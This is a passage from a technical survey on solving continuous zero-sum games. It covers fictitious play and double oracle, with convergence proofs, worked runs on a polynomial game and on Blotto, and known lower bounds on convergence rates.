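| 6 | -0.75 | 1 | 0.028 | 0 |
| 7 | -0.5 | 1 | -0.048 | 0.143 |
| 8 | -0.321 | 1 | -0.082 | 0.25 |

The minimiser keeps choosing 1 until round 32, when the average x passes 0.2, and then chooses -1 until round 45. By then the average x is 0.197, close to the equilibrium choice of 0.2, but the average y is 0.289 and should be 0.56. The exploitability is still 0.43, compared with 0.031 from solving the game on a grid of nine points. This is partly because every x on the list, including the poor early choices, keeps the same weight as the latest one, and the term -2x² penalises the spread in x.

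Fictitious play doesn't need to store the list of past strategies in this game. The players' choices depend only on m, s and the average x, and adding the average of x² is enough to compute the payoff. Finitely many averages are enough in every separable game. A program can update them each round, so the best-response problem never grows. At the end it has to find a mixture with the final averages, which is simple here. If every y is 1 or -1 and the average is m, the probability of 1 is (1 + m)/2.

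### Convergence in zero-sum games

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that fictitious play converges in every finite zero-sum game. The proof allows the players to choose simultaneously or in turn, and Robinson noted that play appeared to converge faster in numerical examples when the players took turns.

An option's score is its total payoff to the maximiser against all the opponent's past choices. In each round, the maximiser picks its highest-scoring option and the minimiser picks its lowest-scoring one. Let G be the maximiser's highest score minus the minimiser's lowest. Then G/t is the sum of the two players' possible gains after t rounds, so the task is to show that G grows more slowly than t.

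The proof is by induction on the size of the game. Let a be the largest payoff in absolute value and take any ε > 0. Suppose the theorem holds for every smaller game that results from deleting options. Then there is a w such that G rises by less than εw/2 over w rounds in any of these smaller games. We divide the rounds of the full game into windows of length w.

- If some option is never the best one during a window, the players act as if it did not exist. They are playing a smaller game, so G rises by less than εw/2.
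- If every option of both players is the best one at some moment in a window, all the scores are close together at its end, because no score can change by more than a per round. G is then at most 4aw, however large it was before.

If we count from the last window of the second kind, G is at most 4aw + εt/2, which is less than εt once t exceeds 8aw/ε. A similar bound holds if there has been no such window.

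Danskin (1954), in *Fictitious play for continuous games*, extended Robinson's convergence result for finite zero-sum games to continuous games. Danskin (1981), in *Fictitious play for continuous games revisited*, describes the earlier theorem as covering continuous games over compact sets, with a proof modelled closely on Robinson's, and generalises it to inexact best responses. RAND's *An Extension of the Brown-Robinson Iterative Process* proves the case of continuous payoffs on the unit square. Ganzfried nevertheless writes that the finite result "does not extend to continuous games", citing only Robinson, whose induction needs finitely many options because it removes them one at a time.

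Ganzfried's remark is therefore wrong for continuous games in the narrow sense, which requires continuous payoffs. Ganzfried's definition also allows discontinuous payoffs, and the theorem can fail for those games. In the Sion–Wolfe game, for example, the lower and upper values differ, so no algorithm can make the two players' guarantees converge to the same value. Adam and colleagues also wrote that little was known about fictitious play in general continuous zero-sum games, although Danskin's theorem covers exactly the class they study.

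Convergence here means that the exploitability of the averages tends to zero, so every weak limit of the averages is an equilibrium strategy. RAND's *Remark on a Theorem of Danskin* also states that the process yields solutions as well as the value. But the averages may have more than one limit. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) shows that in some zero-sum games they approach the set of equilibria without converging to any one of them.

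Hofbauer and Sorin (2006), in *Best Response Dynamics for Continuous Zero-Sum Games*, prove convergence for a different class of games, in which the strategy sets are compact, convex and finite-dimensional, and the payoff is concave in the maximiser's choice and convex in the minimiser's. These games have pure equilibria, and each player responds to the opponent's average action instead of the distribution of past actions. The two best responses can differ in the polynomial game, which is not convex in y. If the minimiser has chosen 1 and -1 with frequencies 0.78 and 0.22, the best response to that mixture is 0.2, but the best response to the average action of 0.56 is about 0.54.

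The theorem still applies to the polynomial game if we treat the averages as the strategies. The possible pairs of averages of x and x² form a compact convex set in the plane, and so do those of y and y². The expected payoff is linear in each pair, so it is both concave and convex. Fictitious play on these pairs is the same as fictitious play on the original game. This argument works for every separable zero-sum game, so it gives a proof of convergence that does not depend on Danskin's.

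*Stochastic fictitious play with continuous action sets* (Perkins and Leslie, 2014) proves that fictitious play converges in two-player zero-sum games with continuous strategy sets when players add some randomness to their best responses.

### How fast it converges

Hofbauer and Sorin's proof first considers players who adjust continuously. Let A be the most the maximiser could earn against the current q, and B the least to which the minimiser could hold the payoff against the current p. A - B is the sum of the two possible gains. Suppose p moves steadily towards a best response α, and q towards a best response β. As q moves towards β, the payoff of α moves towards U(α, β), so A changes at the rate U(α, β) - A. By the same argument B changes at the rate U(α, β) - B. Subtracting gives

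rate of change of (A - B) = -(A - B),

so the sum of the gains shrinks exponentially. Fictitious play moves only 1/t of the way in round t. On that slower clock the exponential decay becomes a decay in proportion to 1/t.

Actual fictitious play is slower because it moves in whole steps. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who breaks ties in a fixed order plays rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times and so on. Each run is longer than the last because the new choice must outweigh a longer history. After t = 9k² rounds, the sum of the gains is 4/(9k), or 4/(3√t). Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 17,800 rounds.

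Robinson's proof gives a much weaker bound, which Harold Shapiro worked out in 1958. If the players have m and n options, the sum of the gains falls at least as fast as t^(-1/(m + n - 2)). On two 17-point grids this is t^(-1/32), so halving the bound takes about four billion times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is always 1/√t, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Daskalakis and Pan gave the first counterexample in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014). Both players choose from the same n options, and the maximiser earns 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. Fictitious play converges at a rate of only t^(-1/n) in this game, but this depends on breaking ties in the most harmful way every round. With a fixed order for ties, it converges at the 1/√t rate.

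Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, removed this loophole with a game that has ten options per player and no ties after the first round. Nine of the options form three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play stays in one copy for about t^(2/3) rounds and then moves to the next. Because of the payoffs between copies, each visit raises the highest score by about t^(1/3), as much as starting from scratch would. After about t^(1/3) visits, the highest score is about t^(2/3), and dividing by t gives a rate of t^(-1/3).

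Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, repeat a similar step to construct, for every whole number k ≥ 2, a zero-sum game with (k + 1)² - 5 options per player in which exploitability falls at the rate t^(-1/k), again without ties after the first round. With k = 8, each player has 76 options, and halving the exploitability takes 256 times as many rounds. Therefore no single power of t works as a rate for all finite zero-sum games. Which kinds of games have the 1/√t rate is an open question.

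The slow examples carry over to infinite games. Suppose each player chooses a probability vector over the options of one of these finite games, and the payoff is the expected payoff of the two vectors. This is a continuous game with infinitely many pure strategies. A unique best response in the finite game is still the unique best response here, so fictitious play starting from the same first choice follows the same path at the same speed. Danskin's theorem guarantees convergence in continuous games, but no polynomial rate can hold for all of them.

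Some authors have looked for faster variants. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) lists anticipatory fictitious play, in which each player also responds to the move the opponent would make next. It also notes that fictitious play is a case of the Frank–Wolfe method, which optimises over a convex set by repeatedly moving part of the way towards an extreme point. The 1/t weight in the averaging formula is then a step size, which a variant may change.

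### Shapley's example

Fictitious play can run on games that are not zero-sum, and if the players' average strategies converge in a continuous game, the limit is an equilibrium. In late rounds the opponent's average is already close to its limit q, so each new choice earns almost the maximum against q. These choices eventually make up nearly all of the player's own average, so the limit of that average is a best response to q.

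The averages do not always converge, however. According to *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021), they converge in zero-sum games and in games where all players have the same payoff, but Lloyd Shapley found a counterexample outside these classes in 1964. One form of it is rock-paper-scissors where a win earns 1 and a loss or tie earns 0. The two players' payoffs add up to 0 after a tie and 1 otherwise. If a tie earned each player 1/2, the payoffs would always add up to 1 and the game would be equivalent to a zero-sum game. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each option with probability 1/3.

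Each player's best response is the option that beats the opponent's most frequent choice. Suppose the first player starts with rock and the second with paper, and a player who is indifferent does not switch. The pairs of choices then occur in runs of the following lengths.

| First player | Second player | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| scissors | paper | 2 |
| scissors | rock | 4 |
| paper | rock | 7 |
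| paper | scissors | 12 |
| rock | scissors | 19 |
| rock | paper | 29 |
| scissors | paper | 44 |
| scissors | rock | 66 |

The players never tie, and they cycle through the six other outcomes forever. The ratio of each run's length to the previous one's approaches 1.466, the solution of λ³ = λ² + 1. In zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, each run is two rounds longer than the last, so a single run becomes a negligible part of the history and the averages converge. In Shapley's game, the latest run always makes up about 32% of all rounds so far, so the averages keep moving.

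When one player is about to switch, the opponent has played two options about 41% of the time each and the third about 19%. At that moment the opponent could gain about 0.22 by moving to a best response, and this gain does not shrink with time. *A closed-measure approach to stochastic approximation* (2021) describes the paths of the averages in such games as Shapley polygons.

### The Blotto run

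Ganzfried tested the version that stores every past strategy on the Blotto game from the previous section, with budgets of 10 and 7 and battlefields worth 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The payoffs are discontinuous, so neither Danskin's theorem nor Hofbauer and Sorin's applies, and the only evidence of convergence is the measured exploitability.

| Rounds | Exploitability | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 0.0494 | 29 minutes |
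| 4,480 | 0.0259 | |
| 5,000 | 0.0307 | 6.9 hours |
| 10,000 | 0.021 | |

The program ran on six cores of a laptop. Exploitability does not fall steadily. Its lowest value in the first 5,000 rounds came at round 4,480, so it makes sense to keep the pair of averages with the lowest exploitability instead of the last pair.

The three battlefields are worth 1 in total, so payoffs range from -1 to 1 and an exploitability of 0.0307 is about 1.5% of that range. Ganzfried instead compares it with the value of the smallest battlefield, and it is 30% of that. It is also more than a quarter of player 1's expected payoff under the final strategies, in magnitude, which is -0.110.

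After 5,000 rounds, player 1 could gain 0.0307 by switching and player 2 could gain 0.0292. Player 1's mixture therefore guarantees at least -0.139, and player 2's holds player 1 to at most -0.079. The upper and lower values of the game should lie roughly between these two numbers, allowing for near-ties and solver tolerances. Player 1 has the larger budget but is at a disadvantage, because player 2 knows where the valuable battlefield is. Randomising still helps player 1 a great deal. An even split of 10/3 per slot would guarantee only -0.8, because player 2 could match it on the two most valuable battlefields for less than 7.

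Later rounds take longer. Nearly half of the 5,000 rounds finished in the first 5,000 of about 25,000 seconds. This is consistent with the time per round growing in proportion to the number of stored strategies, which makes the total time grow with the square of the number of rounds. Between 5,000 and 10,000 rounds, the exploitability fell to about 0.68 of its earlier value, close to the 0.71 that a 1/√t rate predicts. If both trends continued, cutting the exploitability from 0.03 to 0.003 would take 500,000 rounds and almost eight years on the same laptop.

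### Responding to a sample

Ganzfried suggests limiting the computation by drawing K of the opponent's stored strategies at random in each round and computing a best response to those alone. With K = 500, player 1's program would always have 4,500 binary variables, a tenth of the number in the full version after 5,000 rounds. Ganzfried did not test this, but describes the sampling as unbiased, warns that it may produce high variance and poor convergence, and suggests running several copies in parallel and keeping the one with the lowest exploitability.

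Sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the payoff of any fixed option, but not of the best response. In the guessing game with payoff (x - y)², suppose the maximiser has chosen -1 and 1 equally often. The minimiser's best response is 0, which concedes 1. With a sample of K = 1, the minimiser would see only one of the two numbers and copy it, which concedes 2 on average. By the sampling bound from the section on finite mixtures, the error is about 1/√K, up to a factor that depends on the number of options. Unless K grows during the run, some exploitability can therefore remain however many rounds are played. Whatever the value of K, the final check must use the full list, since a best response to a sample does not measure exploitability.

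Another way to shorten the list is to discount the past. Hofbauer and Sorin study a version in which each round counts ρ times as much as the next, for some ρ below 1. With ρ = 0.999, strategies more than 7,000 rounds old together have less than 0.1% of the probability, so a program could delete them. In the games their theorem covers, the averages end up close to the set of equilibria if ρ is close enough to 1, but in general they do not converge to it.

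## Double oracle: solving a growing finite game

Fictitious play gives every stored strategy the same weight, so a poor early choice keeps affecting the average for thousands of rounds. Double oracle also stores past best responses, but in every round it recomputes their probabilities by solving the restricted game, the finite game in which each player may use only the strategies stored so far.

### From robot paths to continuous games

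*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) studies a robot that has to cross a mapped building while an opponent watches with hidden sensors. The robot's pure strategies are paths, and the opponent's are sensor placements. The robot's cost depends on how far it travels and how exposed it is to the sensors, and the opponent tries to make that cost high. If the opponent's mixture of placements is fixed, every cell of the map has a fixed average cost, so the robot can find its best response by solving an ordinary shortest-path problem.

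Their first algorithm, single oracle, stores the paths found so far and solves a linear program over those paths and all possible placements. With two sensors and 100 positions there are 4,950 placements, and the cost maps for all of them would take too much memory. Double oracle therefore stores only selected strategies for both players.

On a map of 54 × 45 cells with 32 placements, a single linear program for the whole problem took 56.8 seconds, while double oracle took 1.9 seconds and 15 iterations. On a map of 135 × 113 cells with 92 placements, the linear program took 8,713 seconds, though its solver was short of memory, and double oracle took 18.3 seconds and 30 iterations.

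The method always ends in a finite game. If neither best response is new, the players' current strategies form an equilibrium of the full game. Otherwise at least one store grows, so a game in which the players have m and n options takes at most m + n - 1 iterations. Adam and colleagues extended double oracle to continuous zero-sum games, where this argument fails because the stores can grow forever.

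### The algorithm

Each player starts with a finite store of pure strategies. One iteration has four steps.

1. Solve the restricted game, which gives a mixture p for the maximiser and q for the minimiser.
2. Find a best response x′ to q and a best response y′ to p, searching all pure strategies and not just the stored ones.
3. Compute the lower bound U(p, y′) and the upper bound U(x′, q). If they differ by at most ε, stop and return (p, q).
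4. Otherwise add x′ and y′ to the stores.

Step 1 is a linear program. If the stores are x₁, …, xₘ and y₁, …, yₙ, the program chooses probabilities p₁, …, pₘ and a number v to

maximise v subject to p₁u(x₁, yⱼ) + … + pₘu(xₘ, yⱼ) ≥ v for every stored yⱼ.

The solver also returns q as the solution of the dual program. Each iteration adds at most one row and one column to the payoff table.

The maximiser's mixture p guarantees the lower bound against every y, and the minimiser's mixture q limits the maximiser to the upper bound, so the value of the game lies between the two. The gap between the bounds equals the sum of the most each player could gain by deviating. If the gap is at most ε, neither player can gain more than ε, so (p, q) is an ε-equilibrium.

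McMahan and colleagues had already suggested using this gap as a stopping criterion for convenience. In a continuous game the criterion is essential, because the algorithm may add a new strategy in every iteration without ever reaching an exact equilibrium.

### A run on the polynomial game

In the game with payoff 5xy - 2x² - 2xy² - y on [-1, 1], suppose both players start with the single number 0.

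| Iteration | Stored x | Stored y | Maximiser's mixture | Minimiser's mixture | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | -1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | -1 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 0, 0.75 | 0, 1 | 0 (5/9), 0.75 (4/9) | 0 (1/2), 1 (1/2) | -1.833 | -0.219 | 1.615 |
| 4 | 0, 0.375, 0.75 | -1, 0, 1 | 0 (7/15), 0.375 (8/15) | -1 (0.225), 1 (0.775) | -0.55 | -0.480 | 0.070 |

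In iteration 1, the maximiser's best response to y = 0 is x = 0, which gives a payoff of 0. Against x = 0 the payoff is -y, so the minimiser's best response is y = 1, which gives -1.

In iteration 2, the minimiser switches to 1. The maximiser's best response to 1 is 0.75, with a payoff of 0.125. The lower bound stays at -1.

In iteration 3, the restricted game's payoffs against y = 0 and y = 1 are 0 and -1 for x = 0, and -1.125 and 0.125 for x = 0.75. The table gives the equilibrium mixtures, which have value -0.5. Against the minimiser's mixture, the maximiser earns 1.5x - 2x² - 0.5, which reaches its maximum of -0.219 at x = 0.375. Against the maximiser's mixture, the payoff is (2/3)y - (2/3)y² - 0.5, and the minimiser's best reply is y = -1, which gives -1.833. The maximiser's mixture does badly against y = -1 because the restricted game included no negative y.

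In iteration 4, the maximiser's mixture has an average of 0.2. Its payoff against y is -0.15 - 0.4y², so the minimiser's best replies are 1 and -1, which are already stored. Against the minimiser's mixture, the payoff 0.75x - 2x² - 0.55 has its maximum, -0.480, at x = 0.1875. The exploitability is now 0.070, compared with 0.43 for fictitious play after 45 rounds.

The gap rose twice before it fell, which Adam and colleagues point out can happen even in finite games. If a user keeps the mixture with the best bound so far for each player separately, the gap between those bounds never rises. After iteration 3, the maximiser's mixture from iteration 1 guarantees at least -1, and the minimiser's latest mixture concedes at most -0.219. The gap for this pair is 0.781, about half that of the current pair.

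From iteration 4 on, the algorithm works like bisection. The maximiser mixes the two stored numbers a and b on either side of 0.2, and the minimiser mixes 1 and -1 so that a and b give the same payoff. The maximiser's payoff is then a parabola with its peak at the midpoint of a and b, which is the next number stored. The gap is the height of this peak above the payoff at a and b, which is (b - a)²/2. Each iteration halves b - a, which divides the gap by four, to 0.018 in iteration 5, 0.0044 in iteration 6 and 0.00002 in iteration 10. The run never reaches 0.2 exactly, because every stored x is a whole number divided by a power of 2.

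### Weights compared with fictitious play

Double oracle and fictitious play both respond to a mixture of past responses. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, describe the choice of weights as the only difference between them. Fictitious play uses the uniform average, while double oracle uses an equilibrium of the restricted game.

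The weights make a large difference. In iteration 4 above, the stores are {0, 0.375, 0.75} and {-1, 0, 1}. If both players played their three numbers with equal probability, the gap would be 2.32 instead of 0.070. The linear program assigns probability zero to 0.75 in the first store and to 0 in the second, although both were useful earlier.

Strategies with probability zero also drop out of the best-response problem. The Blotto programs described earlier need binary variables for every opposing strategy that has positive probability. In fictitious play that is the whole list, while in double oracle it is only the support of the current mixture, which is often much smaller. Double oracle does have to solve a linear program in every iteration, but for most games in this field this takes little time compared with computing the best responses. For McMahan and colleagues, computing the robot's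 shortest paths took at least 90% of the running time.

In finite games, double oracle is also guaranteed to find an exact equilibrium after finitely many iterations, whereas fictitious play is not. In the 76-option game that Abernethy and colleagues built to slow down fictitious play, double oracle needs at most 151 iterations.

### Why the gap closes in a continuous game

For continuous zero-sum games, Adam and colleagues prove that if ε is positive, the algorithm stops after finitely many iterations with an ε-equilibrium of finite support. They also prove that if ε is 0, it either stops at an exact equilibrium or runs forever, in which case every weakly convergent subsequence of its mixed strategies converges to an equilibrium.

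For the proof, suppose the algorithm never stops. Let (pᵢ, qᵢ) be the solution of the restricted game in iteration i, and let yᵢ₊₁ be the minimiser's best response to pᵢ.

1. Compactness of the strategy sets gives a subsequence along which pᵢ converges weakly to some p and qᵢ to some q.
2. Take any y that enters the minimiser's store at some point. From then on the minimiser could use it in the restricted game, so U(pᵢ, qᵢ) ≤ U(pᵢ, y). Continuity of the payoff carries this to the limit, which gives U(p, q) ≤ U(p, y). By continuity the same inequality holds for every limit of stored strategies.
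3. Compactness also gives a further subsequence along which the new responses yᵢ₊₁ converge to some ŷ. Every yᵢ₊₁ enters the store, so ŷ is a limit of stored strategies, and step 2 gives U(p, q) ≤ U(p, ŷ).
4. Now let y be any pure strategy, stored or not. Since yᵢ₊₁ is a best response, U(pᵢ, yᵢ₊₁) ≤ U(pᵢ, y). Continuity gives U(p, ŷ) ≤ U(p, y).

Steps 3 and 4 together give U(p, q) ≤ U(p, y) for every y, so the minimiser cannot gain by deviating from (p, q). By the same argument, neither can the maximiser, so (p, q) is an equilibrium.

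The lower bound U(pᵢ, yᵢ₊₁) never exceeds U(pᵢ, qᵢ), which converges to U(p, q). By step 3, the limit of the lower bounds is at least U(p, q), so it equals U(p, q). The upper bounds have the same limit, so the gap tends to zero and the algorithm stops for any positive ε.

Step 4 uses the fact that yᵢ₊₁ is globally optimal. The stored strategies do not have to fill the strategy sets. For example, in the polynomial game, the minimiser stores only -1, 0 and 1.

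### Why only subsequences converge

The mixtures themselves may not converge, because a best response need not be unique. Adam and colleagues show this by giving one player a second copy of every strategy.

Suppose the maximiser in the polynomial game can also choose from [2, 4], where x + 3 earns exactly what x earns. The oracle can then return each new response from either interval. In iteration 5 of the run above, the maximiser puts probability 14/15 on 0.1875. In iteration 9 it puts the same probability on a newer number, about 0.1992, and this repeats every four iterations with a number closer to 0.2. If the oracle takes these numbers alternately from the original interval and [2, 4], most of the probability moves back and forth between the two intervals forever. The gap still shrinks to zero, and every convergent subsequence converges to an optimal strategy, because 0.2 and 3.2 are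 equally good.

Kroupa and Votroubek never saw the mixtures fail to converge in their test games. The Wasserstein distance between consecutive mixtures fell quickly to zero, though it did not decrease at every step.

### The Sion–Wolfe game

Without continuity, the method can run forever with a large gap between its bounds. In the Sion–Wolfe game, the minimiser wins if their number is higher than the opponent's by less than 1/2. The lower bound is at most the game's lower value of 1/3, and the upper bound is at least its upper value of 3/7, so the gap is at least 2/21, or about 0.095, in every iteration.

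The actual run does worse. It starts with the strategies in Sion and Wolfe's mixtures, which are 0, 1/2 and 1 for the maximiser and 1/4, 1/2 and 1 for the minimiser. Because the stored mixtures are finite, the payoff of a reply takes only finitely many values, so a best response always exists. The oracle returns a stored strategy if one is optimal, and otherwise the midpoint of the interval of best responses.

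| Iteration | Value of the restricted game | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap | New strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | x = 3/8 |
| 2 | 3/7 | 1/7 | 3/7 | 2/7 | y = 7/16 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | x = 15/32 |
| 4 | 3/7 | 1/7 | 3/7 | 2/7 | y = 31/64 |

In iteration 1, the minimiser chooses 1/4 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. Any x between 1/4 and 1/2 beats both numbers, so the upper bound is 1. Once the maximiser adds 3/8, the minimiser's solution of the restricted game is the mixture that holds the maximiser to 3/7. The maximiser's solution puts probability 1/7 on 3/8, and the minimiser can exploit it by choosing a number between 3/8 and 1/2. Each new number makes the other player's highest number below 1/2 obsolete, and the pattern repeats forever.

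The convergence proof fails in step 4 because payoffs jump at the limit. Along the even iterations, the maximiser's mixtures converge to one that plays 0, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7, and the minimiser's replies converge to 1/2. The payoff of this limiting pair is 4/7, but the lower bound is 1/7 at each of these iterations.

Here too, the best mixtures from different iterations do better. The maximiser's mixture from iteration 1 guarantees 1/3, and the minimiser's from iteration 2 concedes at most 3/7. The gap after two iterations is therefore 2/21, and no later iteration can reduce it.

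### Experiments

Adam and colleagues compared double oracle with fictitious play on the smoothed Colonel Blotto game and on two one-dimensional games, in which each player chooses a single number. They ran everything on a laptop. In the one-dimensional games, they started from a random pair of pure strategies and searched a grid for best responses.

In the polynomial game, the bounds of double oracle closed in on the value of -0.48 much sooner than those of fictitious play. The second game uses a test function by Alex Townsend,

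u(x, y) = -cos²((x - 0.1)y) - x sin(3x + y),

with x between -2.25 and 2.5 and y between -2.5 and 1.75. Double oracle again converged quickly, to a maximiser's mixture of four points. Fictitious play produced a spread-out distribution with peaks at the same four points, and Adam and colleagues suggest that its limit may be continuous. The spread may instead be a leftover from earlier rounds. By Danskin's theorem the averages approach the set of optimal strategies, so if the four-point mixture is the only optimal one, the probability between the peaks must eventually vanish.

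Kroupa and Votroubek tested a different polynomial, 2xy² - x² - y on [-1, 1]. In ten iterations and less than a quarter of a second, their program found the pure strategies x ≈ 0.4 and y ≈ 0.63, with a payoff of -0.47. This matches the exact solution. The maximiser's best response to y is x = y², so the minimiser chooses y to minimise y⁴ - y, which gives y ≈ 0.63.

In the smoothed Blotto game, a lead of c or more on a battlefield earns the full score and a smaller lead earns a proportional part of it. With three equal battlefields and c = 1/32, Adam and colleagues found that the algorithm converged much faster when it started from the three strategies that each put everything on one battlefield than when it started from a random allocation.

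They explain this by the form of the best responses. The best response to an allocation (y₁, y₂, y₃) puts c more on two battlefields and 2c less on the third. If all stored amounts are multiples of c, the amounts in the response are too, so the run stays on the grid of such allocations. From a random start, the store fills with allocations off the grid.

They then started from the whole grid, with c = 1/16 and c = 1/32, and the first iteration already had an equilibrium, as it had to. If the opponent uses only grid allocations, the payoff is linear in the player's own amounts except where some amount passes a multiple of c. These boundaries divide the set of allocations into cells. Because the payoff is linear on each cell, it is largest at a corner of some cell. When 1/c is a whole number, all the corners are grid points, so a best response always exists on the grid. An equilibrium of the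 grid game is therefore an equilibrium of the full game.

The smoothed game can therefore be solved as a finite game. With three battlefields, the grid has 153 allocations for c = 1/16 and 561 for c = 1/32, few enough for one linear program. With ten battlefields and c = 1/16, it has more than two million, and double oracle becomes useful because it needs only some of them. Adam and colleagues ran this larger case, with battlefields worth 3 to 12, and found that the speed of convergence seemed to depend more on c than on the number of battlefields. The mixtures for three battlefields resemble the hexagonal solutions that Gross and Wagner found for ordinary Blotto.

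### How many iterations it can take

Adam and colleagues left the speed of convergence as an open problem. If the payoffs are Lipschitz with constant L in each player's choice, a counting argument limits the number of iterations. While the gap exceeds ε, at least one player can gain more than ε/2. That player's new response earns over ε/2 more than every stored strategy against the same mixture, so it must be more than ε/(2L) away from all of them. Each player can therefore add at most 4L/ε + 1 such strategies on [-1, 1].

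For the polynomial game with ε = 0.01, this limit is about 8,400 iterations, while the run above needs six. If each strategy has d coordinates, the limit grows like (L/ε)^d, as the size of a grid does. The worst-case guarantee is therefore no better than that of discretisation, and the advantage of double oracle is that it needs few strategies on typical games.

Zhang and Sandholm show that double oracle can be slow. In their main example, both players choose a whole number from 0 to n - 1. The player with the higher number earns 1, or 2 if it is higher by exactly 1, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose n - 1. Suppose both players start with 0. The best response to 0 is 1, the solution of the next restricted game is for both to choose 1, the best response to that is 2, and so on. Until the last iteration, each player can gain 2 by deviating, so the gap stays at 4 for n - 1 iterations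 and then drops to 0. If the players start with random numbers, the average number of iterations is still proportional to n.

The game has a short description even when n is huge, because the players can write their numbers in binary, one digit at a time, without seeing each other's digits. With 20 digits there are about a million options, and the number of iterations is exponential in the number of digits. Zhang and Sandholm prove similar results for games in which players see each other's past moves, but they assume that the algorithm breaks ties in the most harmful way.

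The example carries over to continuous games. Suppose the players can choose any real number from 0 to n - 1, and the payoff between whole numbers is defined by linear interpolation in each choice. Every choice is then equivalent to a mixture of its two neighbouring whole numbers, so the best responses and the whole run are the same as before. If we rescale the choices to [0, 1], the Lipschitz constant L is 2(n - 1), so the number of iterations can grow in proportion to L, as in the counting argument.

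Double oracle can reach an approximate equilibrium quickly even when it is slow to reach an exact one. In another of Zhang and Sandholm's games, one player picks one of n strings and the other tries to guess it. Every equilibrium uses all n strings, so an exact solution requires storing all of them, but double oracle finds a 1/t-equilibrium after 2t iterations.

### Choosing a better mixture to respond to

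In iteration 3 of the polynomial run, the maximiser's mixture guaranteed only -1.833, because the linear program tested it only against y = 0 and y = 1. Playing the same two stored strategies, 0 and 0.75, with probabilities 11/15 and 4/15 could have guaranteed -0.7. A large gap can therefore come from the weights as well as from the stored strategies.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, study rules that choose the mixture from the payoffs of the restricted game alone, including its equilibrium and the uniform average. They prove that for each such rule and every N, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with N options per player in which the method either never reaches an equilibrium or needs at least N - 1 iterations. This holds even if the game has an equilibrium with small support size S, for any odd S. A rule designed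 for that particular game could reach an equilibrium in at most S + 2 iterations, but it would need payoffs from outside the restricted game.

To fix this, they compute responses to several mixtures and estimate, for each candidate response, the lowest exploitability that the store would allow if it were added. They then add the candidate with the best estimate, together with a best response to the resulting mixture. In their experiments, where neural networks learn the responses, this reached low exploitability with fewer additions than earlier methods, but each addition requires more computation.

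*Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* (2023) gives an algorithm in which the players instead take turns. The player whose turn it is approximately solves the game in which only the opponent is restricted to stored strategies, then adds the whole support of that solution to their own stored strategies. The added strategies must move the value in that player's favour by an amount proportional to ε.

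The bound on the number of best-response calls depends on the longest pattern in the game that resembles the larger number game. In such a pattern, each player has m ordered strategies, and the payoff is at least ε above some threshold when a given player's strategy comes later in the order than the opponent's, and at or below the threshold otherwise. In a continuous game, the pattern is finite for every ε because strategies that are close enough have nearly the same payoffs. In the Sion–Wolfe game, the numbers just below 1/2 form an infinite pattern.

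### Solving the restricted game only approximately

Other work since 2021 replaces the linear program with gradual updates. *Online Double Oracle* (Dinh, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses multiplicative weights. In every round, this rule multiplies each stored strategy's probability by e^(ηg), where g is the strategy's payoff against the opponent's current mixture and η is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. When a new best response enters the store, all weights become equal again. In a finite game, the gap of the average strategies after T rounds is at most of order √(k ln k/T), where k is the final size of the larger store.

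The rate depends on k, which nobody knows in advance. Dinh and colleagues describe k as proportional to the size of an equilibrium's support, but Zhang and Sandholm's number game is a counterexample. Its equilibrium uses one strategy per player, but a method that starts from 0 has to store all n numbers, because the best response to any mixture that includes the highest stored number is at most one above that number.

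*Virtual Double Oracle* removes the restart. The total payoff a new strategy would have earned over all past rounds equals the number of rounds times its payoff against the opponent's average strategy, so one evaluation gives the weight it would have if it had been stored from the start. If two old strategies have weights 2 and 1 and a new one gets 3, the new probabilities are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, whereas a restart would make all three equal. This improves the rate to √(k/T) if the penalty for inserting strategies grows no faster than k. The experiments support this condition, but the paper does not prove it. The rate also covers only deviations to stored strategies.

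In games with many successive moves, such as poker, the accuracy to which each restricted game is solved affects the total number of samples needed. *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (Tang, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) analyses a version that solves each restricted game to a much stricter tolerance than the one before. The number of samples this version needs can grow exponentially with the number of situations in which a player has to decide, while the paper's periodic version needs only polynomially many. *Sample-Efficient Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) gets a bound that is polynomial in the size of the final restricted game by adjusting how often the restricted game grows.

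## Games with several players or without opposed interests

Double oracle relies on two properties of two-player zero-sum games: the game has a single value, and a linear program solves every restricted game. Games with more players, or with players whose interests partly agree, generally have neither property.

### Equilibria with different payoffs

Suppose two firms sell the same good at a price of 15 minus the total quantity. A firm that produces anything pays a setup cost of 15 and has no other costs. If the other firm produces y, the best positive quantity is (15 - y)/2, but producing is worthwhile only if y is at most about 7.25. The game has three pure equilibria.

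| First firm's quantity | Second firm's quantity | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 0 | 41.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 7.5 | 0 | 41.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

The example comes from *Computing Nash equilibria for integer programming games*, where Carvalho, Lodi and Pedroso list only the two equilibria with one active firm.

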